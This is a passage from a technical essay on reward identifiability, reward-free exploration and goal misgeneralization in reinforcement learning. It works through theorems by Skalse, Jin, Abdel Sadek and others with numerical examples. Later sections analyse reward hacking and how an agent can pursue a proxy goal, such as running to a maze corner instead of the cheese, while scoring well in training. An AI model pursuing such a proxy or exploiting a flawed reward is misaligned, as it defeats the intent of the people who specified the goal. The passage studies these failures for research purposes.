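If rewards are exact, it only matters which state-action pairs the data miss. With probability at least 1 − p, N episodes include every pair for which $\mu_h(s,a)$ is at least $\ln(SAH/p)/N$, since each of these pairs goes unvisited with probability at most p/(SAH). For the missing pairs, μ is smaller than that, so the limit on the ratios gives

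$$\sum_{\text{missing}} q^\pi_h(s,a)=\sum_{\text{missing}}\frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\,\mu_h(s,a)\;\le\; SAH\cdot\frac{\ln(SAH/p)}{N}.$$

Two rewards between 0 and 1 that match on all the data can differ by at most 1 at each missing pair, so the right side also bounds the difference between any policy's returns under the two rewards. This bound falls to ε after $SAH\ln(SAH/p)/\varepsilon$ episodes, which is about 480,000 episodes for 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.2 and p = 0.05.

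With noisy rewards, the agent estimates the reward of each pair by averaging about $N\mu_h(s,a)$ observations, which leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{N\mu_h(s,a)}$. Requiring this accuracy at all SAH pairs at once adds only a logarithmic factor. As in the exact case, pairs with too few visits for a useful average add little to any policy's return. For the others, the Cauchy–Schwarz step that Ridel and Cohen apply to errors in the model also works for errors in the rewards, and it limits the total error in any policy's return to order $\sqrt{SAH^2/N}$.

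Up to logarithms, the agent therefore needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to rule out every reward that would change some policy's return by more than ε. In the example this is 4 million.

The bound has one of its two factors of H because it covers every policy. For a single policy chosen in advance, errors at different pairs partly cancel, and the variance of its estimated return is at most of order SAH/N, so estimating that return to within $\varepsilon$ would take only $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. But another policy may visit pairs whose rewards are all overestimated, and then the errors add up over the H steps.

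Preparing to plan for every reward takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 8 billion in the example, which is SH = 2,000 times as many. The extra factor of S arises because each state-action pair has many possible successors but only one average reward to estimate. The extra factor of H arises because an error in an estimated transition can affect every later reward in the episode, while an error in an estimated reward affects only one step.

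The figure of 4 million assumes that the agent already has the exploration policy. If it has to find one without knowing the transitions, Ridel and Cohen's method takes on the order of 32 billion episodes in the same example, so nearly all the episodes go to learning how to explore. The bound also depends on the limit on the sum of the ratios. The pool method of Jin and colleagues caps each ratio at 2SAH, and a deterministic policy uses up to SH pairs, so that cap alone would allow a sum 2SH times as large and raise the bound by the same factor.

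### When only whole episodes are scored

These calculations assume that the agent sees a separate reward at every step. Often the data contain less, such as a score for a whole episode or a record of what an expert did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which differences between rewards stay hidden in each kind of data, even with unlimited data. The paper studies episodes that never end, with a discount factor γ, and rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that can depend on the current state, the action and the next state s′.

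Potential shaping is one such difference. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose γ = 0.9 and one square of a maze has a potential of 10, while all others have 0. Entering the square then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it on the next move subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole episode, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does.

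Shaping changes the reward for entering the square, so it is easy to detect from the rewards of individual steps. It cannot be detected from the returns of complete episodes alone if Φ is zero at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that such shaping is the only difference between rewards that cannot be detected from these returns, apart from differences on transitions the agent can never reach.

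The proof constructs the potential. It starts with two rewards that give every complete episode the same return, and with the episodes that begin with a particular route to state s. If the two rewards give the route different returns, their returns for the rest of the episode must differ by the opposite amount. This holds whatever follows, so the difference after s is the same for every continuation. It is also the same for every route, since the same continuation can follow any route to s. The difference after s is therefore a single number for each state, which is the potential.

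Many systems learn a reward from people who compare two episodes and pick the better one. In a common model of their mistakes, the odds of choosing an episode grow exponentially with its advantage in return. Under this model, the difference in return can be calculated from how often people prefer one episode to the other. If they prefer it 73% of the time and the scale of the noise is 1, the difference is about 1. Comparisons therefore provide the same information about the reward as the returns themselves, except that they can't reveal a constant added to the return of every episode.

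Comparisons without mistakes contain less information than comparisons with mistakes, because they give only the order of the returns. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 2, and another leads to 3 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action is better on average, 2 against 1.5. If the 3 becomes a 5, the gamble is better, with an average of 2.5, but the order of the three outcomes is the same, so perfect comparisons of outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the extra information in comparisons with mistakes depends on having the right model of those mistakes and unlimited data.

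### When only behaviour is observed

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert pursuing it. Another difference between rewards that doesn't show in behaviour is what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over successor states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching the first and 0 for the second has the same average as the reverse, so an agent that maximizes expected return has no reason to act differently under the two rewards. Anyone who sees the reward of each transition, or the returns of individual episodes, can tell them apart.

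An optimal policy hides far more than shaping and redistribution. Two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state exactly when there is a function Ψ(s) such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\tilde r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under r and for no others. Ψ gives the best return from each state under the new reward. Anyone who wants a different reward with the same optimal behaviour can choose Ψ freely, then choose any positive penalty for each action that should remain suboptimal, and solve for the average rewards.

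With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown average rewards, one for each state-action pair. If every state has one optimal action, the construction allows any 100 values of Ψ and any 300 positive penalties. So the optimal policy doesn't determine any of the 400 rewards. It shows which action is best in each state, but not how much worse the others are.

Even this assumes that the expert takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

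The expert's episodes leave even more of the reward undetermined, because an optimal policy visits only some of the states. In the states it never visits, the reward can be anything that doesn't make leaving the expert's route worthwhile. For example, a side passage could contain a huge reward if entering it carried an even bigger penalty. By contrast, the returns of all possible episodes determine the reward of every reachable transition up to shaping, including transitions that a good policy would avoid.

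An expert who makes random errors reveals more than a perfect one. In a common model, the expert takes every action with some probability, and the probability rises with the action's value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse experts who maximize reward plus κ times the entropy of their choices, where κ is known. If T(s′ | s,a) is the probability of each next state, the rewards that explain the expert's policy π are those of the form

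$$r(s,a)=\kappa\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The action probabilities determine how much worse each action is than the best one, which fixes 300 of the 400 numbers in the example. The other 100 are the values v(s), and any choice of them fits the data equally well.

| Data from one environment, in unlimited amounts | Differences that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Reward of every possible transition | Rewards of impossible transitions |
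| Return of every possible episode | Shaping that is zero at the start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes | The same, plus a constant added to every return |
| Policy of an expert who errs at random | Shaping and redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Episodes of an optimal expert | The same, plus almost any change in states the expert never visits |

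Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that every kind of data in the table, except comparisons without mistakes, is enough to find a policy that is optimal under the true reward in that environment, at least from its usual starting states.

### When the transitions change

The same ambiguity can do great harm when the transition probabilities change. In a two-state environment, an action in state 1 might lead to either state with probability 1/2. The true reward is 0 for both outcomes. A second reward is 5 if the agent stays in state 1 and −5 if it moves to state 2. Both rewards average 0, so the expert's behaviour does not distinguish them.

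If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the action is still worth 0 under the true reward, but under the second reward it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. With rewards of −50 and 50, it would be worth −10, and other choices of rewards could give it any other value.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, one can choose any number as the average reward in the second environment. Some reward has these averages, yet redistribution makes it indistinguishable from the true reward in the first environment. To construct it, they assign a reward to each next state, for each such pair, so that the average is the true one under the old probabilities and the chosen number under the new ones. These two conditions are linear equations, and they always have a solution because two different probability distributions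 are never multiples of each other. The theorem applies to anything calculated from action values, including optimal policies and the policies of experts who err at random.

The theorem depends on rewards having no size limit. In the two-state example, if the probability of staying rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + η, the false reward must have size 1/(2η) for the action to appear to be worth 1. A change of one percentage point therefore requires a reward of size 50. If all rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1, the same change can alter the apparent value by at most 0.02 per step. The worst case thus requires either a substantial change in the transitions or very large rewards.

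Redistribution also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the work of Jin and colleagues, there is no reward to shift between next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier analyses made this assumption and so missed part of the ambiguity. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the task. Adding states to the model can always remove a reward's dependence on the next state, but the data must then include the added states.

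Shaping can still mislead when rewards depend only on states and actions. Suppose action a leads to state x and action b to state y, with γ = 0.9, and give x a potential of 10. The shaped reward adds 9 for taking a and subtracts 10 for leaving x. These cancel after discounting, so shaping doesn't affect the choice between a and b in this environment. If a new environment swaps the two destinations, taking a still adds 9 but now leads to y, where nothing is subtracted. Taking b adds nothing and leads to x, where leaving still subtracts 10. Someone who had inferred the shaped reward from behaviour would now prefer a by 18 in discounted return, although the true reward may favour neither.

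### Choosing the environments

Observing an expert in several environments can remove reward ambiguity that any one environment leaves. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can choose any transitions and then observes the expert's optimal action in every state. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes the optimal behaviour in any environment, so the goal is to find the rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

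The method starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert choose, in each state, between staying there forever and moving to its partner. The expert's choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

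In every other state, the experimenter then offers the expert a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state, with probability α, or the best. If the expert stays, the state's reward is at least 1 − α. Adjusting α separately for each state lets each experiment halve the remaining uncertainty about every reward. Learning the rewards of d states to an accuracy of ε each takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 are enough.

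So few experiments are needed because each one tests a separate question in every state, and the experimenter can choose the most useful questions. In the cheese example, a maze that distinguishes the two goals takes about a thousand episodes to appear on average. An experimenter who can place the cheese needs only one maze, with the cheese and the corner in opposite directions, to find out which one an expert is seeking.

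Real experimenters can rarely rearrange an environment at will. When they must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest picking, each time, the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards still consistent with the evidence. They prove that this rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tested the idea on a 10 by 10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single environment, even the best choice of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in at least one square.

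In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) keep the environment fixed and add known rewards to the expert's unknown reward. In each state the expert chooses between staying and moving to a reference state with reward 0. If the expert leaves a state once the added reward falls below −0.3, the expert's own reward for that state is 0.3. About log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to find the rewards of all states at once, each to within ε.

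Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. If an adversary repeats the same task forever, the learner may never identify the reward, but it will stop making mistakes on that task after one demonstration. They prove that the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, whatever the tasks. The learner acts on the reward at the centre of the region it still considers possible, and each mistake lets it discard about half of that region. It then encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller than the old one's by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$.

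### When two experts are enough

If experts err at random, observing them in two environments may be enough to determine the reward, even if the environments weren't designed for this purpose. According to Cao and colleagues, each expert's policy determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. If both experts pursue the same reward, the rewards derived from their policies must agree at every state-action pair, which gives SA linear equations for 2S unknown values. When the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Unlike in Amin and Singh's setting, the scale is also determined, because the known κ relates how often the experts err to differences in reward.

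In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test that is easy to calculate. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the discount factors. The test uses a matrix that has $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ beside $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ for each action, with the results for all actions stacked. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2S-1$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 400 rows and 200 columns, and its rank must be 199.

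The two environments can be similar. Rolland and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares where a move sent the agent to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. Observing experts in both versions was enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as was observing two experts in the same version who discounted the future at different rates.

If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose a wind blows across the grid and the agent receives a bonus whenever it blows from the north. The agent gets this bonus however it acts, so its behaviour contains no evidence of the bonus. For the same reason, the bonus isn't needed to predict behaviour under a different wind. Rolland and colleagues found that four experts were enough to train an optimal agent for a new distribution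 of winds in a windy grid with 400 states, even though they were not enough to identify the reward.

They show that a reward inferred from two environments always works in a third if and only if observing an expert there would add nothing to what the first two experts reveal about the reward. This condition is much weaker than identifying the reward, and it can be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

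These tests need accurate estimates of the transitions, because a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix and make an unidentifiable reward seem identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. The second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the test, must exceed $\sqrt{2A}$ times the larger discount factor times the error in the estimated transition matrices. With $A = 4$ actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5 times the error.

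### Exploring for any objective

Reward-free exploration can supply good estimates of transitions, and one line of work uses it to infer rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, accept that demonstrations cannot single out the true reward. They ask instead how well any proposed reward fits the expert's behaviour. Their measure is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return under the proposed reward r:

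$$\max_\pi V^\pi_r-V^{E}_r,$$

where $V^\pi_r$ is the expected return of policy π under r and $V^E_r$ is the expert's. A reward is fully compatible with the demonstrations if this is zero.

In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, which are worth 1, 0.99 and −1 to her, and takes the muffin. If a proposed reward swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, her choice falls only 0.01 short of the best option, so the reward fits almost perfectly. If a proposed reward gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup, her choice falls short by 2. Both rewards would fail the test in earlier theory, which was only whether a reward makes the expert exactly optimal.

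A reward can have a small shortfall and still be inaccurate. A reward that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup also has a shortfall of only 0.01, although its values for the cake and the soup are badly wrong. The expert only ate the muffin, so the demonstrations contain no information about how the cake compares with the soup.

To calculate the shortfall under r, Lazzati and colleagues estimate the expert's return from the demonstrations alone. Estimating the best possible return requires exploration, because it depends on what other policies could achieve, including in states the expert never visited. The agent does not know in advance which rewards it will have to judge, so their algorithm explores without a reward, using the method of Ménard and colleagues in tabular environments and that of Wagenmaker and colleagues in linear MDPs. Afterwards it can judge any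 reward without further exploration.

In tabular environments, judging every possible reward by its fit with behaviour takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. For a small number of rewards known in advance, the number of episodes falls by a factor of $S$. On the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations suffice. In the example with 100 states, these formulas give 8 billion episodes of exploration and 80 million demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Judging every reward this way takes about 2,000 times as many episodes as separating rewards that the agent can observe directly.

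Their later paper, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), extends the method to experts who fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range, and to learners who cannot explore and have only a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, the number of episodes sufficient for the method grows with $1/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the data-collection policy visits any state-action pair. This is the same dependence on μ as in the simplest case, where two rewards differ in one place. Pairs that the policy never visits remain unknown, so the measure of fit has to allow for every way the environment might behave there.

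Lazzati and colleagues propose a more general problem called objective-free exploration. An agent explores an unknown environment without knowing its task, and must then be able to solve any task from a given class to within ε, with high probability. If the class contains every task of optimizing a reward and every task of judging a reward against demonstrations, reward-free exploration is enough. In tabular environments, it is also as efficient as possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that the same data may also be enough to imitate an expert when the states it visited are known but its actions are not.

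## Whether full coverage would stop a proxy from passing for the goal

With good enough coverage, data that include rewards can separate any two reward functions that would give some policy noticeably different returns. An agent trained with such coverage will not end up pursuing a proxy if training includes every situation the agent will meet, rewards it correctly in each, and leaves no room for a serious mistake in any of them. Each of these conditions can fail even when the agent explores as well as the theorems require.

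### The argument from coverage to goals

Suppose the mouse trains in every maze it will later face, with the cheese in every possible position and a reward only for reaching it. Where the cheese and the corner are far apart, a mouse that runs to the corner earns less than one that runs to the cheese. If training continues until the policy earns the highest possible return from every state, the mouse will never give up the cheese for the corner.

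This is true almost by definition, but the condition "from every state" is essential. Training usually measures only the return from the starting square, so a policy can earn the highest possible return from there and still do the wrong thing in squares its route never crosses. Mistakes in those squares don't lower that return, but they begin to matter if something later pushes the mouse off its route. Training must therefore correct what the policy does in those squares, not just include them in the dataset.

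Real training also stops short of the exact optimum. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Regret is never negative, so a good result in one maze cannot cancel a bad one in another. If training draws a maze with probability q and brings the average regret down to ε, the regret in that maze is at most ε/q. With 100 equally likely mazes and an average regret of 0.001, no maze can have a regret above 0.1. For a maze with a probability of 0.0001, the same average would allow a regret of 10, which is no limit when returns cannot exceed 1. The policy could therefore fail in that maze even though training includes it.

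### What the reward-hacking theorem rules out

The case for coverage would be weaker if many proxies were free of any conflict with the true goal, since no data on returns could then count against them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that hardly any such proxies exist. They define two rewards $r$ and $\tilde r$ as hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

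$$V^{\pi}_{r}<V^{\pi'}_{r}\quad\text{and}\quad V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}>V^{\pi'}_{\tilde r}.$$

A true reward $r$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π′ has a higher return than π under $r$ but a lower return under $\tilde r$. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A reward is trivial on the set if it gives every policy the same return. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank all the policies in the same order.

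The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies are equivalent on that set if it contains an open set. An open set is one where every sufficiently small change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains one, so the theorem covers it. In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The theorem also allows two equivalent rewards, such as a reward and twice that reward, which never conflict.

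The proof is short for policies that can depend on the past. If two non-trivial rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture can follow the best policy for the whole episode with probability x and the worst policy otherwise, so its return rises linearly with x under either reward. Another policy might have the same return as the mixture with x = 0.4 under the true reward and the same return as the mixture with x = 0.8 under the proxy. The mixture with x = 0.6 would then be better than this policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the rewards would conflict. Rewards that never conflict must therefore match each policy to the same mixture, which makes their rankings identical.

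A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make one random choice at the start and remember it. For these policies, the proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancies, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two rewards' directions coincide, some change in occupancies raises one return and lowers the other, and a small enough change of this kind stays within an open set.

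Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, the two rewards never rank two choices in opposite orders. If it can choose rooms at random, they sometimes do. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy.

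The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, because the set of policies within ε of the best proxy return contains an open set for any ε above zero. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

This partly supports the argument for coverage. Any non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true goal must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, so complete data on returns contain evidence against it. But the theorem gives no minimum size for this conflict, so it may be too small for training to correct, as when the cheese is rarely away from the corner.

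Two rewards can also rank policies differently while agreeing on the best one. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 3 for the attic and 1 for each of the other rooms. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, so exact optimization produces the same behaviour and does not reveal the difference, though data on the reward for each room would. If the robot later has time for only the attic or the other two rooms, the proxy favours the attic by 3 to 2, while the true reward favours the other rooms by 2 to 1. Reward invariances such as potential shaping cause similar problems when the environment changes.

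*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of unhackability is too restrictive to identify reasonable proxies, because only a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling can meet it. Skalse and colleagues grant that the definition is arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if they conflict only over policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true goal. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such policies. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

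For finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, they proved that every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them as the true reward does or reverse them. The correction does not affect the theorem about open sets.

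### Being able to pursue a goal and pursuing it

The reward-free guarantee of Jin and colleagues covers any reward the planner is later given. The same dataset makes the planner good at reaching the cheese or the corner, whichever is rewarded. The guarantee concerns ability and has no bearing on which goal an agent will adopt if it has to learn the goal from training.

Even this ability is approximate, because the planner works in a model learned from limited data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of reward hacking to such models. Two models of an environment are exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the models are equivalent or one of them makes all policies equally good. We should therefore expect a planner's model to misrank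 some policies even with full coverage. Jin and colleagues' lemma limits the size of these errors, since a model that values every policy to within ε can reverse the order of two policies only if their true returns differ by less than 2ε.

Exploration gives an agent the knowledge to pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a converse, that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent receives each goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, where f is its failure rate.

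The environment must be finite and fully observable, with transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. If P is the probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two versions of a goal. Suppose P = 0.2, and the agent must try the action 50 times, returning to the same state after each try. It can begin with action a, in which case the particular next state must then occur at most k times, or with action b, in which case that state must occur more than k times. The agent's first action therefore shows which version it chose.

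The first version succeeds with a probability of 44% for k = 9 and 58% for k = 10. An agent with f = 0.1 must choose the second version when k is 9 and the first when k is 10, since the other choice would fall too far short of the best. The switch at 10 out of 50 shows that P is about 0.2. The 50 tries have two subgoals each and the initial choice adds one, so n is 101. With these numbers, the general bound on the error is 0.06.

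This may not hold for rare transitions. If P is 0.001, the bound with the same n and f is about 0.005, five times P, so an agent could be this competent without having learned that the transition ever happens. For the bound to fall to half of P, the agent would have to be equally competent at goals with about 8,900 subgoals.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. For goals of depth up to 100, the mean error fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000.

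The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals are all one step ahead, because Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one need not represent any transition probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to partly observable environments, provided that f is below 1/2. With P = 0.2 and 50 tries, the bound on the error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. Cifuentes also shows that competence at goals with only two alternatives is enough to recover the transition probabilities from deterministic agents.

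All these theorems take the goal as given. A policy and its goal determine a model of the environment, and a model and a goal determine a policy, but a model alone does not determine a goal. A mouse may know exactly how to reach both the cheese and the corner, yet training may still leave open which one it heads for. If it heads for the wrong one, more knowledge would make it better at getting there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention the risk that methods that keep an agent capable in new situations could make outcomes worse if they do not also prevent goal misgeneralization.

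*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to use an agent's training history and its behaviour in familiar situations to predict which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar ones. According to the paper, researchers do not yet understand how such behaviour arises well enough to predict it.

### How often the proxy must cost something

Even without such a theory, one can ask whether training would accept a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer this by classifying the levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C, though other such policies may do well on the true goal in the same level.

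Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment, when all other levels are non-distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best true return in training,
- earns the best possible proxy return in deployment, and
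- falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level but does badly on the true goal in the distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment every level is distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.5.

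The same calculation shows when the policy stops being acceptable. It loses more than C in each distinguishing level, so its training loss lies between αC and α. With C = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.02, this gives:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Training loss of the proxy policy | Within 0.02 of the best? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 to 0.001 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.005 to 0.01 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.015 to 0.03 | Only if it loses at most 2/3 on average in distinguishing levels |
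| 5% | 0.025 to 0.05 | No |

A designer could also keep the share at 1% and train more precisely, which would exclude the policy once ε was at most 0.005. If training found the exact optimum, any share above zero would be enough.

The theorem shows that a proxy policy can be within ε of the best in training, but not that training will produce one, since a policy that goes for the cheese is also within ε. Which policy results depends on the tendencies of the learning algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

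### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The second theorem covers a different training method, minimax expected regret. An adversary picks the levels where each policy's regret is highest, and training aims for the policy that keeps this highest regret as low as possible. Any policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment. In the example, this bound is 0.02, whereas ordinary training allowed a regret of more than 0.5.

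The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the result holds for every proxy.

The adversary must look for high regret rather than low return. An adversary seeking low return could always choose mazes in which walls seal off the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the mouse would learn nothing about which goal to pursue. Regret is also zero in a sealed maze, so an adversary seeking high regret has no reason to choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against low returns can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

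If the adversary is imperfect and finds levels whose regret is only within η of the highest, the limit on the trained policy's regret rises from ε to ε + η. When the policy cannot observe the whole level, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, and the limit rises by that amount.

The theorem does not require anyone to know the proxy or the distinguishing levels in advance, but it applies only to deployment on levels available to the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest methods with other assumptions, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.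 In their experiments, current methods did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret.

### Why exploration does not make rare levels common

Both lines of work lead to a further conclusion about rare levels. It is an inference from their definitions, and neither paper proves it. If the level is part of the state and the environment draws a certain level with probability q at the start of an episode, no policy can be in any of that level's states with a probability above q. Every such state therefore has

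$$\lambda_h(s)\le q.$$

If q is below the significance threshold δ, all the level's states are insignificant, and the reward-free guarantee can hold even if the data contain none of them. In the earlier example with 100 states, δ was 2.5 in a million, so a level that came up once in a million episodes would be insignificant however well the agent explored.

Most of the levels in the examples above are far more common than that. A reward-free explorer would collect data in them, and a planner with the right reward could work out what to do there. But when returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy can fail completely in any group of levels whose total probability is at most ε and still be within ε of the best overall. With a tolerance of 0.02, an agent could thoroughly explore the 1% of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal, and its final policy could still ignore the cheese in all of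 them.

The reward-free guarantee also assumes that starting states keep coming from the same distribution. Suppose deployment always uses a level that had a probability of 0.01 during exploration. Policies can now visit its states up to 100 times as often, so the bound on the coverage ratio also grows 100-fold. In the proof by Jin and colleagues, the error from significant states grows with the square root of this ratio, so the bound on that error grows tenfold. Collecting 100 times as many episodes would undo this increase. If the level's states were insignificant during exploration, the guarantee no longer bounds the error, because the model of those states may be completely wrong.

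A designer with a simulator can avoid this by making the choice of level the agent's first action. For any given level, some policy could then reach it with certainty, and a reward-free explorer would seek out rare levels as it does other rarely visited states. Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose the level and rewards it for picking those where the current policy does badly.

### Coincidences that remain

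An agent cannot explore states that it cannot reach in training. If every training maze has the cheese in the corner, none of them distinguishes reaching the cheese from reaching the corner (α is zero), so even an adversary that chooses among those mazes cannot find one that does.

Mistakes in the reward are a separate problem, because coverage only exposes goals that differ from the reward the agent receives. A programmer who has only pictured mazes with the cheese in the corner might write a reward function that checks whether the mouse has reached the corner. Running to the corner is then optimal in every maze, and a mouse that goes for the cheese has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that looks for regret would pick those mazes, and more thorough training on them would make the mouse more reliable at ignoring the cheese.

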